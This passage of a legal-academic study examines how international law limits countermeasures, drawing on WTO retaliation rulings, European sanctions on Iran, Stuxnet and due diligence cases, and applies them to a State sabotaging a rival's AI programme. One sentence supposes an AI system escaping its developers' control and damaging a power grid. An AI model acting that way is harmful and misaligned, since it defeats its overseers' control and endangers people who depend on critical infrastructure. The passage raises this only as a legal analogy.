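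The tribunal that heard the complaint by Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle against Mexico in 2007 did not need a calculation of this kind, because it found that Mexico could have pressed the United States without harming foreign investors. Mexico had taxed soft drinks containing sweeteners other than cane sugar, mainly corn syrup, in which the two companies had invested. It said the tax was meant to make the United States comply with its obligations on agricultural trade and dispute settlement under the North American Free Trade Agreement.

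The dispute was between two governments, but the tax fell on companies that had not broken any agreement. It also suited Mexico's own sugar producers, and the United Nations summary says only that Mexico imposed the tax "ostensibly" to secure compliance.

A countermeasure must pass the tribunal's test to be lawful, but passing is not enough. For example, a government planning to sabotage a rival's laboratory would have to explain why it could not stop selling equipment to the laboratory instead, but a good explanation would not show that the sabotage was proportionate.

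### The injury, or what it takes to secure compliance?

Suppose a breach costs the injured State 10 million dollars a year and earns the responsible State 50 million. Retaliation worth 10 million matches the injury, but the responsible State still makes 40 million and may well continue. It has a financial reason to comply only if the retaliation costs it more than 50 million. Since the purpose of countermeasures is compliance, the limit should arguably be whatever is needed to achieve it.

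WTO arbitrators applying the general standard have rejected this argument. In the 1916 Act case, they agreed that retaliation was fundamentally meant to induce compliance, but held that it must stay equivalent to the injury to avoid becoming punitive. The EC, the party seeking to retaliate, agreed, telling the arbitrators that punitive sanctions might well be the best way to induce compliance but that WTO rules did not allow them. The arbitrator in *Upland Cotton* took a similar view of the Articles on State Responsibility, noting that they generally distinguish the purpose of countermeasures from their permitted level.

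The main exception is prohibited subsidies, for which the WTO's subsidies agreement allows "appropriate" countermeasures. Howse and Staiger complain that in one such case, about American tax breaks for exporters, the arbitrator largely abandoned proportionality as a limit. But the arbitrator was applying a special rule, so the case only weakly supports a general limit based on compliance.

They also mention a possible middle course, in which retaliation would count as punitive only if it took more from the responsible State than that State gained from the breach. In the example above, the ceiling would be 50 million dollars instead of 10 million. This would at least remove the profit from breaking the rules, and a State's gain is sometimes easier to estimate than the harm its neighbours fear. But Article 51 does not mention gain, and the gain from leading in a new technology could be as speculative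 as the danger.

Enzo Cannizzaro, an Italian lawyer whose book on proportionality the Commission cites in its commentary, gave the purpose of a countermeasure a larger role. He argued in a 2001 article that countermeasures serve several functions and that each should be judged by the function it performs. Some restore a legal balance, as the American order against Air France did. Howse and Staiger cite him for the view that a State can do this by suspending a matching obligation. Other countermeasures are meant to coerce, and these should be judged by whether the pressure is appropriate to that aim. He thought the aim itself must also be reasonable in view of the breach.

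Thomas Franck, an American scholar, was more interested in who decides what is proportionate. In a 2008 article on countermeasures, he accepted that the principle that a response should be proportionate to the wrong that provoked it is often vague, but thought a second opinion from a court or another outside body could make it more definite. WTO arbitration fits his account well. In *Upland Cotton*, the arbitrators cut Brazil's figure by nearly nine-tenths before Brazil could act on it. When a State secretly sabotages a rival's project, any second opinion comes only afterwards.

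The Commission's commentary, by contrast, treats compliance as the purpose of countermeasures and the injury as a separate limit on them. Cannizzaro's approach better explains why a matching suspension and an act of coercion feel different, but it depends a good deal on how the injured State describes its own aim. The commentary's approach is safer when no arbitrator will check the figures first.

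The effect of retaliation depends partly on who bears it, so a limit based on injury restricts its effect less than it seems to. Spamann suggests that the EC's proposed law would have put little pressure on the United States, because it would have cost each American exporter too little to give any of them much reason to lobby for repeal. Heavy tariffs on a few products might exert more pressure, because exporters facing ruin will complain to their own government. Congress repealed the 1916 Act in December 2004, ten months after the arbitrators had authorised almost no retaliation. The United States thus complied without heavy retaliation, though this does not show that the ruling caused the repeal.

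The choice between compliance and injury as the limit on countermeasures matters most when only a drastic act would stop the feared event. Suppose a State is carrying out a hazardous project in breach of a treaty. The breach has so far cost its neighbour 5 million dollars, and the State will not stop unless it stands to lose 2 billion. If the limit is what it takes to induce compliance, the neighbour may inflict the full 2 billion, even if the danger later turns out to be imaginary. If the limit is the injury, and only verifiable losses count, it may inflict only about 5 million, which would not stop the project.

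That second result is hard to accept if the danger is real and extreme. But it is probably better to argue about what counts as part of the injury, including how much weight to give a well-supported risk. Evidence of danger at least bears on how much harm the neighbour faces, whereas the 2 billion reflects only how much the other government wants its project.

A drastic act may also fail to meet Article 49's requirement that countermeasures be taken to induce the responsible State to comply. Tariffs and asset freezes leave that State to decide whether to comply, and the injured State can lift them when it does. If saboteurs destroy the project, its government has nothing left to decide. The injured State could reply that the breach has stopped, which is all it was entitled to demand. But destroying a State's project is hard to describe as inducing that State to comply.

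## Iran's nuclear programme: sanctions and sabotage before any weapon

In 2010 the Stuxnet malware damaged more than 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, and in January 2012 the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil. Iran had no nuclear weapon at the time, and nobody had proved that it was building one. Both actions were taken because of what Iran's nuclear programme might one day produce, and no arbitrator checked the size of either response beforehand, as WTO arbitrators do. But Iran had also made promises about the programme and broken some of them, which changes the legal position considerably.

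### What Iran had promised, and to whom

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) distinguishes States that have nuclear weapons from States, including Iran, that have agreed not to get them. Article II forbids Iran to manufacture or otherwise acquire such weapons. Article III requires it to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Iran has always argued that this right covers enrichment, which can produce fuel for a power station or, if taken further, material for a bomb.

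According to Singh (2014), in *Countermeasures and the Iranian Nuclear Issue*, Iran had concealed facilities at Natanz and Arak for nearly 18 years before the world learned of them in 2002. In September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran's "failures" and "breaches" of its safeguards agreement amounted to non-compliance. Iran had not properly reported its nuclear material, what it did with that material, or where it stored and processed it. The IAEA referred the case to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and by June 2010 it had imposed four rounds of sanctions.

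In November 2011 the IAEA published its evidence of "possible military dimensions" to the programme, including a document that would have given Iran partial knowledge of how to build a warhead. The European Union and the United States responded with sanctions that went well beyond those of the UN Security Council.

The accusation of manufacturing a weapon was the most serious and the hardest to prove. Singh cites the American lawyer Dan Joyner, who argues that Iran did not breach Article II. There was much wider agreement that Iran had broken some safeguards obligations, although Singh considers their scope unclear. Iran had also clearly continued enriching uranium after the Council told it to stop.

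Iran owed these obligations to different parties. Its safeguards agreement was with the IAEA, an organisation rather than a State. It owed its NPT obligations to the treaty's other parties, and the UN Charter required it to obey the Council. Israel probably feared an Iranian bomb more than anyone, but it has never joined the NPT, so an Iranian breach of that treaty could not make it an injured State entitled to take countermeasures.

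### Which States were injured?

In 2009, before the oil embargo, Calamita argued in *Sanctions, countermeasures, and the Iranian nuclear issue* that the NPT is an "integrated" agreement, so when one party fails to comply, every other party may treat itself as injured and take countermeasures. He also thinks many States have taken countermeasures over breaches of multilateral obligations that did not injure them, though the subtitle of *Third-Party Countermeasures* calls that practice "ambiguous".

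Singh disagrees because of the wording of Article 42, which requires the breach to radically change the position of all the other States "with respect to the further performance of the obligation". He reads "the obligation" as the one the responsible State broke. The United States never promised not to manufacture nuclear weapons, so an Iranian breach of that promise cannot affect how the United States performs it. Similarly, Iran's failure to submit a safeguards report does not stop Japan from admitting inspectors.

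Singh's reading fits the text, but its result is odd. He accepts that a breach of Article II would threaten the whole structure of the NPT, yet on his reading hardly any party could respond as an injured State. Calamita's view better explains why States join such treaties, but it makes the size of the injury harder to determine, a problem Singh's reading avoids. If all 27 members of the European Union were injured in 2012, each could claim that the breach endangered the entire non-proliferation system, and the same injury would be counted 27 times. James Crawford's proposal in 2000 that each State should respond only to its own injury would at least have required the members to divide that injury among themselves.

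The Security Council's resolutions do not clearly solve the problem of standing. Singh treats Iran's violations of those resolutions as irrelevant to whether a State may take countermeasures of its own. Franchini (2023), in *Extraterritorial sanctions in response to global security challenges*, argues that every UN member has a legal interest in the others carrying out the Council's decisions, and that countermeasures can fill gaps in their enforcement. The argument mainly concerns States that extend the Council's own sanctions to companies abroad. It gives less support to an oil embargo, which the Council had not ordered.

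He also recalls a 1996 American law that penalised foreign companies for investing in Iranian or Libyan oil and gas. The law invoked Security Council resolutions against Libya, but for Iran it relied on the United States' own allegations about terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The European Union protested strongly. By 2012 the EU was itself sanctioning Iran's oil industry, but it restricted only European buyers.

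### Did the embargo need an excuse?

On 23 January 2012 European foreign ministers banned the purchase, import and transport of Iranian crude oil and petroleum products, and related finance and insurance. Existing contracts could run until 1 July, according to Karam's *EU Oil Embargo and Sanctions Against Iran* (2012). That year's measures also froze assets of Iran's central bank. The EU could freeze the funds of businesses that gave the Iranian government material, logistical or financial support. The European Court of Justice considered this criterion in *National Iranian Oil Company v Council* (2016).

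Iran is not a member of the WTO, so WTO rules did not require European governments to give it free access to their markets. Unless some other treaty protected the trade, much of the embargo was probably retorsion, which Article 51 does not limit. The freeze on the central bank's assets is more likely to need an excuse. Franchini notes in *When Finance Becomes a Weapon* that sanctions on central banks raise questions of both State immunity and proportionality.

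In August 2012, François Hollande, the French president, claimed that France had a "responsibility" to strengthen the sanctions against Iran. The lawyer Pierre-Emmanuel Dupont replied in *France’s ‘responsibility’ to strenghten sanctions against Iran* (Arms Control Law, 2012) that any additional sanctions would "necessarily" be countermeasures. That seems too sweeping, since whether a sanction is a countermeasure depends on what it does.

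Dupont's main objection was that it was "at least very doubtful" that States could take any countermeasures, whatever their size, once the Security Council had imposed its own measures. He relied on Alain Pellet, a member of the International Law Commission, who had told the Commission that States were then no longer free to decide on countermeasures as they wished. Calamita believed that States could still take countermeasures, and Singh assumed so for his analysis. If Dupont is right, even a small European countermeasure was unlawful, whether or not it was proportionate.

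If Calamita is right, Iran faced two sets of sanctions with different limits. Mirko Sossai, an Italian lawyer, explains that one should judge UN sanctions, unlike countermeasures, by their objectives and humanitarian effects. He does not discuss how to combine the two. It seems reasonable to ask a State that adds its own measures to show what part of its injury the UN sanctions had not addressed. Otherwise each set could look moderate on its own while the total was far too heavy.

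### Reporting failures, lost confidence or a future bomb

The European Union never made clear what injury it was responding to. *Iran's (Non-)Compliance with its Non-Proliferation Obligations Revisited*, an unsigned DIPublico article apparently also by Dupont, examines a European statement that called the sanctions a response to "Iran's violations of its international obligations". The statement mentioned resolutions of the Security Council and the IAEA's Board, but did not expressly say that Iran had broken the NPT or its safeguards agreement. The article calls it "very dubious" that the oil embargo and the central bank freeze met the conditions for countermeasures.

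The article also disputes the 2005 finding of non-compliance. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the "exclusive purpose" of the checks is to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The article argues that the reporting failures did not amount to non-compliance because the IAEA had no conclusive evidence of diversion. But if Iran had to report its nuclear material and did not, it broke that obligation whether or not it diverted anything.

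The lack of proven diversion is more relevant to the gravity of the breach, because failing to report material that stays in a civilian laboratory is less serious than failing to report material being diverted to a bomb. Singh similarly distinguishes late paperwork from failing to disclose that a facility exists. By his standard, Iran committed a fairly grave breach by hiding facilities for nearly two decades, even without a weapon.

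European governments could have made the breach look graver by alleging diversion, but they would have needed stronger evidence. DIPublico argues that charges of exceptional gravity require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and in its 2011 report the IAEA had claimed only "overall credibility" for the documents. A State that proves a modest breach should not choose a response suited to a very serious one that it probably cannot prove.

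On the day of the embargo, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany said that Iran had "failed to restore international confidence" in the peaceful nature of its programme. This loss of confidence is probably the best candidate for an "injury suffered", because it did not depend on a prediction. The NPT entitled the other parties to an assurance that the programme was peaceful, and by 2012 they had already lacked a reliable one for years.

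The size of this injury depends on the subject of the assurance. When a neighbour stops reporting its enriched uranium, governments may have to plan for a war, whereas the loss of confidence when it stops reporting its fish catch is only a nuisance. A feared catastrophe can therefore affect the comparison by showing how important the broken promise was, without being treated as a loss that has already happened. The Commission's commentary on Article 51 allows this.

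Hollande said that Iran's programme had "no credible civilian purpose" and that an Iranian nuclear weapon would be unacceptable. In Global Issues' *EU-IRAN* (2012), Stuart Eizenstat, a former American official, said Europeans feared that an Iranian bomb might "unravel the entire nonproliferation regime" and that, without tougher sanctions, Israel might attack and start a war he called "catastrophic". Such a war would result from an Israeli decision as well as an Iranian breach, so on the strict view of causation in the WTO's cotton yarn case, a government could not attribute all of the damage to Iran.

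Later findings make it even harder to treat an Iranian bomb as part of the injury. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found that none of this work went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. It had no credible indications of such work after 2009 or of any diversion of nuclear material.

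Simonen (2015) argues in *Should False Assumptions about Iran´s Nuclear Program be Reviewed by EU Courts?* that European judges should take these findings into account, because sanctions need a "sufficiently solid factual basis". She suggests that Iran may not have committed the earlier wrong that the sanctions were responding to. Her argument is strong against sanctions that assumed an active weapons programme in 2012, but weaker against sanctions for concealment and lost confidence, because the findings do not show that Iran had reported everything it should have. Chatham House would also judge proportionality by what a government could reasonably know when it acted.

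The findings show how much an estimate of the injury depends on which injury is counted. If European governments had counted a probable bomb in 2012, their estimate would have looked badly inflated three years later, whereas one based only on the lost assurance about Iran's programme would have needed little revision.

Iran's losses were large. *EU Sanctions Against Iran* (2012) observed that the comprehensive measures Europe had adopted since 2010 were already "taking a toll on the country as a whole" before the embargo took full effect. Neither Singh nor DIPublico puts a figure on the damage. If the European measures cost Iran 20 billion dollars a year and a nuclear war in the region would cost 2 trillion, Iran's annual loss would equal the expected loss from a breach that created a 1 per cent chance of such a war each year. Nobody in 2012 could have shown whether the real chance was above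 or below 1 per cent, let alone how much of it came from Iran's breach of safeguards. A loss of 20 billion a year looks very heavy when compared with the reporting failures alone, which had cost other States little money.

The governments also described their purpose differently. The Italian Foreign Ministry said in *Iranian nuclear programme, total EU embargo by July* (2012) that the embargo was meant to halt enrichment. Catherine Ashton, the EU's foreign policy chief, said in The Forward's *European Union Adopts Iran Oil Embargo* that the pressure was meant to make Iran take seriously a request to negotiate. The Italian aim can satisfy Article 49 because the Security Council had already required Iran to suspend enrichment. Pressure to accept a new agreement, with limits that Iran was not already obliged to observe, would be harder to defend.

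Europe could lift the embargo if Iran complied, but sanctions can last too long. Damrosch thinks the UN sanctions on Iraq had legitimate aims, including the removal of its weapons of mass destruction, but that keeping such harsh measures in place for more than twelve years led to a humanitarian disaster and a crisis of legitimacy.

In 2018 the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions. That October the International Court of Justice unanimously ordered it to exempt food, medicine and aircraft spare parts. Damrosch notes that this was not strictly a countermeasures case. The Court did act on a risk, since the order was provisional and meant to prevent irreparable harm. But the risk was to Iranians from the sanctions, and the fear of a nuclear-armed Iran did not override it.

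### Stuxnet

Stuxnet raises a different problem because it physically broke machines. No State has publicly accepted responsibility for it. In *“Below the Threshold” Cyber Operations*, Schmitt (2014) assumes for the sake of analysis that the United States and Israel were behind it.

If Stuxnet was a use of force, it could not be a countermeasure, no matter how little damage it did or how serious Iran's breach was. The American lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen report in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that many people argue it was a use of force, but that no State has asserted this. Schmitt also records disagreement over whether it was an "armed attack", which would have allowed Iran to respond in self-defence.

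The argument for calling the operation force is that a bomb that broke 1,000 centrifuges would obviously be force, and it should not matter that software did the same thing. The argument against is that the operation damaged machines rather than people, and States have not been willing to call an operation on this scale force. Their silence is some evidence of customary law, but it is weak, because Iran may not have wanted to advertise the damage and other governments may have wanted to keep their own options open. The argument from physical effects seems stronger, although the law is not settled.

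Even if Stuxnet was not a use of force, it may have been unlawful. Corn and Jensen do not think any rule makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, but they accept that it can be wrongful if it coerces a State in matters the State is entitled to decide for itself. Schmitt suggests that damaging computer infrastructure in another State can infringe that State's sovereignty. On either view, an operation intended to make Iran give up enrichment could well have needed a legal excuse.

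As a countermeasure, the malware would most naturally have responded to Iran's refusal to suspend enrichment. It damaged the machines that the Security Council had told Iran to stop using. Its connection to the breach was much closer than that of freezing an unrelated bank account, which makes proportionality easier to argue. But the Council had not authorised anyone to break the machines, and a State relying on this breach would still have had to show that it was an injured State.

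Physical destruction can be proportionate. The embargo almost certainly cost Iran far more than the loss of 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran could replace. Two lawyers quoted by Damrosch, writing about American seizures of Iranian assets, say that financial damage is generally considered reversible. If the sabotage damaged only equipment that Iran had no right to operate, and money could compensate for the loss, one can at least argue that it was commensurate with years of defiance.

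The argument is less convincing if the injury was the loss of confidence. Breaking a centrifuge does not help inspectors learn where Iran keeps its uranium, and an attack by an unknown State may make a government less willing to let them in.

If the injury was the feared bomb, the loss of 1,000 centrifuges looks small, but so would the loss of every other centrifuge in Iran and of the surrounding region's power supply. Once the expected injury is a nuclear war, Article 51 limits almost nothing. A government planning to sabotage an AI programme would be tempted to reason the same way, since the loss of one data centre looks small beside the end of civilisation.

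Secrecy made Stuxnet even harder to justify. Nobody told Iran who had damaged its centrifuges or what it had to do to prevent more damage, so it is hard to see how the operation could induce compliance. This objection arises under Article 49, but it also affects proportionality, because a State cannot adjust secret damage in response to the other side's behaviour as it can a tariff.

A plea of necessity would have avoided the problem of standing. But if the IAEA's later account is right and the work never went beyond studies, a bomb was not imminent in 2010 in the sense the Danube judgment required.

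The military attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 were uses of force, so the law of self-defence governs them, not Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility. Israel attacked in June 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked together on 28 February 2026. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) reports a broad consensus among international lawyers that the second operation was unlawful, because neither State had suffered an armed attack or faced an imminent one. Schmitt had been open to treating the 2025 operation as lawful anticipatory self-defence, but he and two colleagues saw no similar justification in 2026. The first operation had set back the nuclear programme, which made it harder to call the remaining threat imminent. Governments were often more forgiving than lawyers. Belgium's foreign minister said that the 2026 operation did not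 comply with the rules but was "justified for global security". As a possible alternative to the existing rules, Just Security also discusses a "right to self-preservation", under which the law could not prevent a State from protecting itself against an existential threat.

### What the treaties added to the fear

If the NPT and the Security Council's resolutions had not bound Iran, it could have enriched uranium in secret on its own territory without breaching any comparable obligation. Other States might have been just as afraid, and they could have stopped buying its oil where no treaty protected the trade. But they would have had no breach to justify freezing its central bank's assets or damaging its centrifuges.

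Because the NPT also requires reports and inspections, a State can breach it years before it has a weapon, when it can still correct the breach. If the treaty had prohibited only the use of nuclear weapons, no State could have taken countermeasures until one had been used. But an early breach is usually small, so although other States can respond sooner, they are not entitled to respond as if a nuclear attack had already happened.

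Other States also did not have to rely entirely on their own suspicions. Calamita thinks the case for countermeasures is strongest when a treaty's monitoring body has found a breach, and Franchini also thinks an institutional finding strengthens the case for unilateral action. DIPublico objects that the IAEA was itself a party to Iran's safeguards agreement and could not give a binding judgment on it. That is a fair point about the IAEA's authority, but its inspectors had spent three years investigating before the Board reached its finding in 2005. A government that sabotages a rival's laboratory based on its own intelligence has no comparable investigation or finding to support its action.

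Finally, the obligations gave Iran a way to end the pressure by accounting for its material, admitting inspectors and suspending enrichment. In December 2015 the IAEA closed its file on the programme's possible military dimensions, and in January 2016 the nuclear agreement suspended most of the sanctions. A State that merely fears a rival's programme cannot easily offer such terms, because the rival cannot prove, even by opening its laboratories, that it will never build what the State fears.

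## Pulp Mills and the climate opinion: breach before harm

Iran's treaty obligations allowed other States to complain of a breach long before Iran could have built a bomb. If no treaty limits a rival's AI programme, the general obligation the rival is most likely to breach is the duty to prevent serious harm to other States, which binds every State under customary international law. But if a State breaches that duty only when the harm occurs, the first lawful countermeasure would come after the catastrophe.

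### A duty to take care

The duty grew out of disputes between States. In 1941 the arbitrators in the *Trail Smelter* case, about fumes drifting from Canada into the United States, held that no State may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another, and required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held more broadly, in the *Corfu Channel* case between Britain and Albania, that a State must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other States' rights. The Court cited both decisions in its July 2025 advice to the UN General Assembly on what States must do about climate change, published in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The advice does not bind States, but it is the Court's fullest recent account of the duty.

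The duty requires a standard of care that lawyers call due diligence, but it does not require success. If a government inspects a dam competently and the dam bursts because of a flaw nobody could have found, the government has not broken the duty, even if many people drown across the border. If it never sent an inspector, it has broken the duty, at least once the dam bursts.

If a private company owns the dam, the government answers for its own failure to regulate the company, so nobody has to show that the company acted on the government's behalf. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), a companion to the Articles on State Responsibility, gives an example. After the company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry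 carefully enough. A government could not escape the same duty over dangerous AI systems by pointing out that private laboratories build them.

How much care a State owes depends on what could go wrong. In the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration, the United States argued for diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject", while Britain proposed the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators leaned towards the American standard and thought that a State whose laws were too weak had to change them. Under the climate opinion, the required care likewise increases with the probability and seriousness of the possible harm. It also increases with a State's resources, so a rich country with advanced laboratories would have to do more than a poor one.

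### Whether carelessness is enough

Under Article 14(3) of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a State breaches an obligation to prevent a particular event "when the event occurs". In 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, the International Court applied this rule to the duty to prevent genocide and held that a State breaches that duty only if genocide takes place.

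The rule makes some sense, because it is odd to accuse a State of failing to prevent something that has not happened and may never happen. It also spares governments from claims over every risk they mishandled without consequences. When the event is a catastrophe, however, the rule makes the duty almost useless as a basis for countermeasures.

The Court confirmed in the climate opinion that the duty to prevent harm applies where there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has occurred yet. But a duty can apply for years before anyone breaches it. In many countries the police can fine a careless driver who hits nobody, while a pedestrian can sue only after an accident. The question is whether a state breaches the duty to prevent harm through carelessness alone, as with the fine, or only once harm occurs, as with the lawsuit.

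Article 14(3) does not postpone the breach of some related obligations, because they do not require a State to prevent an event. If a State must assess a project's risks, or warn its neighbours before it builds, it breaches the obligation by going ahead without doing so. The Court has twice found breaches of this kind without finding any significant harm.

### Two mills and a road

In 1975 Argentina and Uruguay agreed on a Statute for the river Uruguay, which runs between them, and on a joint commission to administer it. Uruguay later authorised two pulp mills on its bank, near Fray Bentos. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay did not tell the commission about the works before it issued the first environmental authorisations for each mill and for a port terminal next to one of them, and that it also failed to notify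 Argentina of the plans.

The International Court of Justice (2010) held by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations under the Statute. It rejected, by eleven votes to three, the claim that Uruguay had breached its substantive obligations, which included preventing pollution. The American Society of International Law notes that the judges examined both sides' evidence in detail before reaching this conclusion.

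The Court's remedy was a declaration that Uruguay had broken the law, which it considered "appropriate satisfaction". Satisfaction is reparation for injuries that money does not easily measure, and it can also take the form of an apology. The Court did not order Uruguay to dismantle the plant, which Uruguay had argued would be disproportionately onerous because of the lost jobs and revenue.

One could object that this outcome lets a State build first, accept a reprimand later, and keep the factory. The Court said that the two kinds of obligation are linked, because notifying and consulting a neighbour helps to prevent harm, but it also held that a State answers for them separately. As a result, Argentina proved a breach but obtained almost no remedy.

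Uruguay had broken a treaty, so the case offers little guidance on what a State must do without one. The dispute over Costa Rica's Route 1856 is more useful on that question. Costa Rica had built the road along the San Juan river, which belongs to Nicaragua, without first assessing its environmental impact. The International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015) treats the assessment as part of the general duty of due diligence.

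The judges held that before starting a project, a State must find out whether the project risks significant harm across the border. If it does, the State must carry out a proper assessment, and if that confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the neighbour where this is necessary to decide on precautions. Costa Rica had not shown that it made the initial check for risk.

The Court found that the road had carried a risk of significant harm because it was large and close to the river, deforestation could cause erosion, natural disasters were possible, and two internationally important wetlands were nearby. Costa Rica produced an "Environmental Diagnostic Assessment" and other studies only after construction had begun, and the Court held that the assessment had to come before construction. It also found no emergency that justified building immediately.

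The Court found that Nicaragua had not shown that the road significantly harmed the river's shape, navigation, water quality or wildlife. Experts' models and estimates suggested that sediment from the road made up at most 2 per cent of the river's total load. The lack of significant harm did not excuse Costa Rica, because the breach depended on what it should have investigated before it built the road. Likewise, a State that let a laboratory run a dangerous experiment without any assessment could not defend itself by pointing out that nothing had gone wrong.

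The remedy was again a declaration. The Court saw no grounds to order Costa Rica to stop anything and considered compensation inappropriate without significant harm. It also declined to bar Costa Rica from building further along the river without an assessment. In the other half of the joined case, the Court held that Nicaragua had, among other breaches, violated Costa Rica's territory by digging channels there, and that it owed compensation for the material damage.

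The Court did not examine whether Costa Rica had breached a general duty to notify and consult Nicaragua, because Costa Rica had never carried out the assessment on which that duty would have depended. A State that refuses to look for a risk may therefore commit fewer separate breaches than one that finds the risk and hides it. That is hard to defend as policy, although the refusal is itself a breach.

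### What the Court said in 2025

In the climate opinion, the Court came closer to saying that carelessness alone is a breach. It wrote in paragraph 409 that a State which does not exercise due diligence in preventing significant environmental harm "commits an internationally wrongful act". In paragraph 433 it added that responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable to a State, "whether the act causes harm or not". Harm is necessary only for a reparation claim.

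These passages leave some doubt about whether a breach can occur before harm. Paragraph 433 restates the general position that damage is not required unless the obligation requires it, and Article 14(3) concerns obligations that do depend on an event. Paragraph 409 directly addresses the duty to prevent harm, but its test comes from the 2007 judgment on genocide, where the Court combined that test with the rule that there is no breach before the event. In paragraph 429, the Court described the wrongful act as conduct "causing significant harm to the climate system" in breach of a State's obligations.

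The Court also declined to say when a breach occurs. Some governments had relied on Article 14, which covers continuing breaches, and Article 15, which covers breaches made up of many acts. The Court replied in paragraph 423 that answering would require examining a particular State's conduct, which was beyond the scope of the opinion. It also did not need to decide whether carelessness that causes no harm is a breach, because the General Assembly had asked about States that "have caused significant harm", and the Court found that greenhouse gases were already causing such harm.

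The better reading is probably that a State can breach the duty through carelessness alone, because a duty to take care makes more sense if failing to take care breaches it. Paragraph 409 supports this view. But the point is unsettled, and a government that took countermeasures on this basis would do so at its own risk. Its position would be stronger if it could show that the other State had skipped an assessment, as in the road case.

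The Court was clearer on scientific uncertainty. It said that States must take appropriate measures when there is reliable evidence of a risk of significant harm, but should not delay prevention merely because the science is uncertain. It adopted an earlier ruling by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a State fails in its duty of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". States must also look for the scientific information they need, as far as their resources allow.

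"Plausible indications" is a much lower standard than the near-certainty the Court required in the Danube case before a distant peril could excuse Hungary's breach. The difference is reasonable because Hungary was trying to excuse its own breach, whereas the climate opinion requires the State creating the danger to address it before the evidence is complete. The same evidence may therefore oblige a State to investigate its AI programme but be far too weak to excuse a rival's sabotage under a plea of necessity.

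The Court called the standard of care for the climate "stringent", and Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, summarises it as a duty on States to "do their utmost" to mitigate climate change. The standard is this strict partly because the evidence is strong. The Court relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate change, and treated the risk as indisputable. Experts disagree much more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so the stringent standard does not automatically carry over to AI. But the severity of the possible harm also raises the standard, and few harms would be more severe than an AI catastrophe.

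### Low probability, disastrous harm

The International Law Commission's Prevention Articles apply to lawful activities that involve a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm". Article 2 defines this risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission explains in its commentary that the "combined effect" of an accident's probability and the magnitude of its impact is what matters.

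A factory with a 10 per cent chance of causing 100 million dollars in damage abroad poses the same expected loss, 10 million dollars, as a reactor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing 1 trillion dollars in damage. The Articles could well cover both, but probably not a workshop with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing 100 million dollars in damage. The Commission did not tell States to multiply probability by damage, though, and it did not say how improbable a disaster must be before they may ignore it.

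Whether a risk exists in the legal sense depends on what "a properly informed observer" knew or should have known, not on a rival's alarm or a laboratory's confidence. The answer can change over time. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and notes that new scientific knowledge may reveal a weakness nobody had noticed. An AI programme that looked harmless when it began could likewise come within the duty once tests revealed a dangerous capability.

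Here international law comes close to the economist's expected loss, but it uses the idea to decide when a State must take care and how much. Applying the calculation directly to Article 51 would be a mistake. If a government overestimates a risk when regulating its own laboratories, it only pays for some unnecessary precautions, but the same error in choosing a countermeasure damages its rival.

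It is doubtful whether the Prevention Articles cover AI development at all. They cover harm to people and property as well as the environment, but only if it results from the activity's "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary and social policies, for example. An AI system that put millions of foreigners out of work would presumably fall outside the Articles, while one that made a chemical plant explode would at least meet this requirement.

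Even then, the Commission requires the harm to follow from a physical quality of the activity itself. In its example, a stockpile of weapons falls within the Articles because the explosive materials might blow up by accident, not because somebody might use the weapons in a war. By analogy, a criminal's use of an AI system to design a poison looks like the use of weapons in a war, since it depends on somebody else's decision. A system that escaped its developers' control and damaged a power grid looks more like the accidental explosion. Unlike explosives, though, software is dangerous because of what it does when somebody connects it to other machines. A court could fairly easily extend the Articles to accidents like the grid damage, though their text does not require it.

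The Articles are not a treaty and do not cover all of the law. As of July 2015, the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on the Commission's drafts. The customary duty may be broader than the Articles. The *Corfu Channel* principle refers to other States' rights in general, and the *Alabama* dispute concerned a neutral State's failure to stop private shipbuilders from supplying warships to one side in a civil war, not environmental harm. The climate opinion extends the duty from problems between neighbours to global problems, but only environmental ones.

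Some recent writing on AI also relies on what a State should have foreseen. Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that a State that uses AI in cyber operations without adequate testing or supervision should be responsible for the predictable results, even unintended ones. His argument concerns harm from systems that States use, so it does not show that a State breaches any duty merely by developing a system carelessly.

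### The size of an injury that has not yet hurt anyone

Suppose a State breaches the duty, by skipping an assessment or through carelessness, but no harm has occurred yet. Article 51 then requires the injured State to compare any countermeasure with the injury from that breach. The river cases suggest that this injury is small. If a court's declaration of the breach was enough to repair it, a countermeasure costing billions of dollars is hard to call commensurate. The injured State might withhold notices about its own projects or suspend a scientific exchange, but it could hardly justify crippling an industry.

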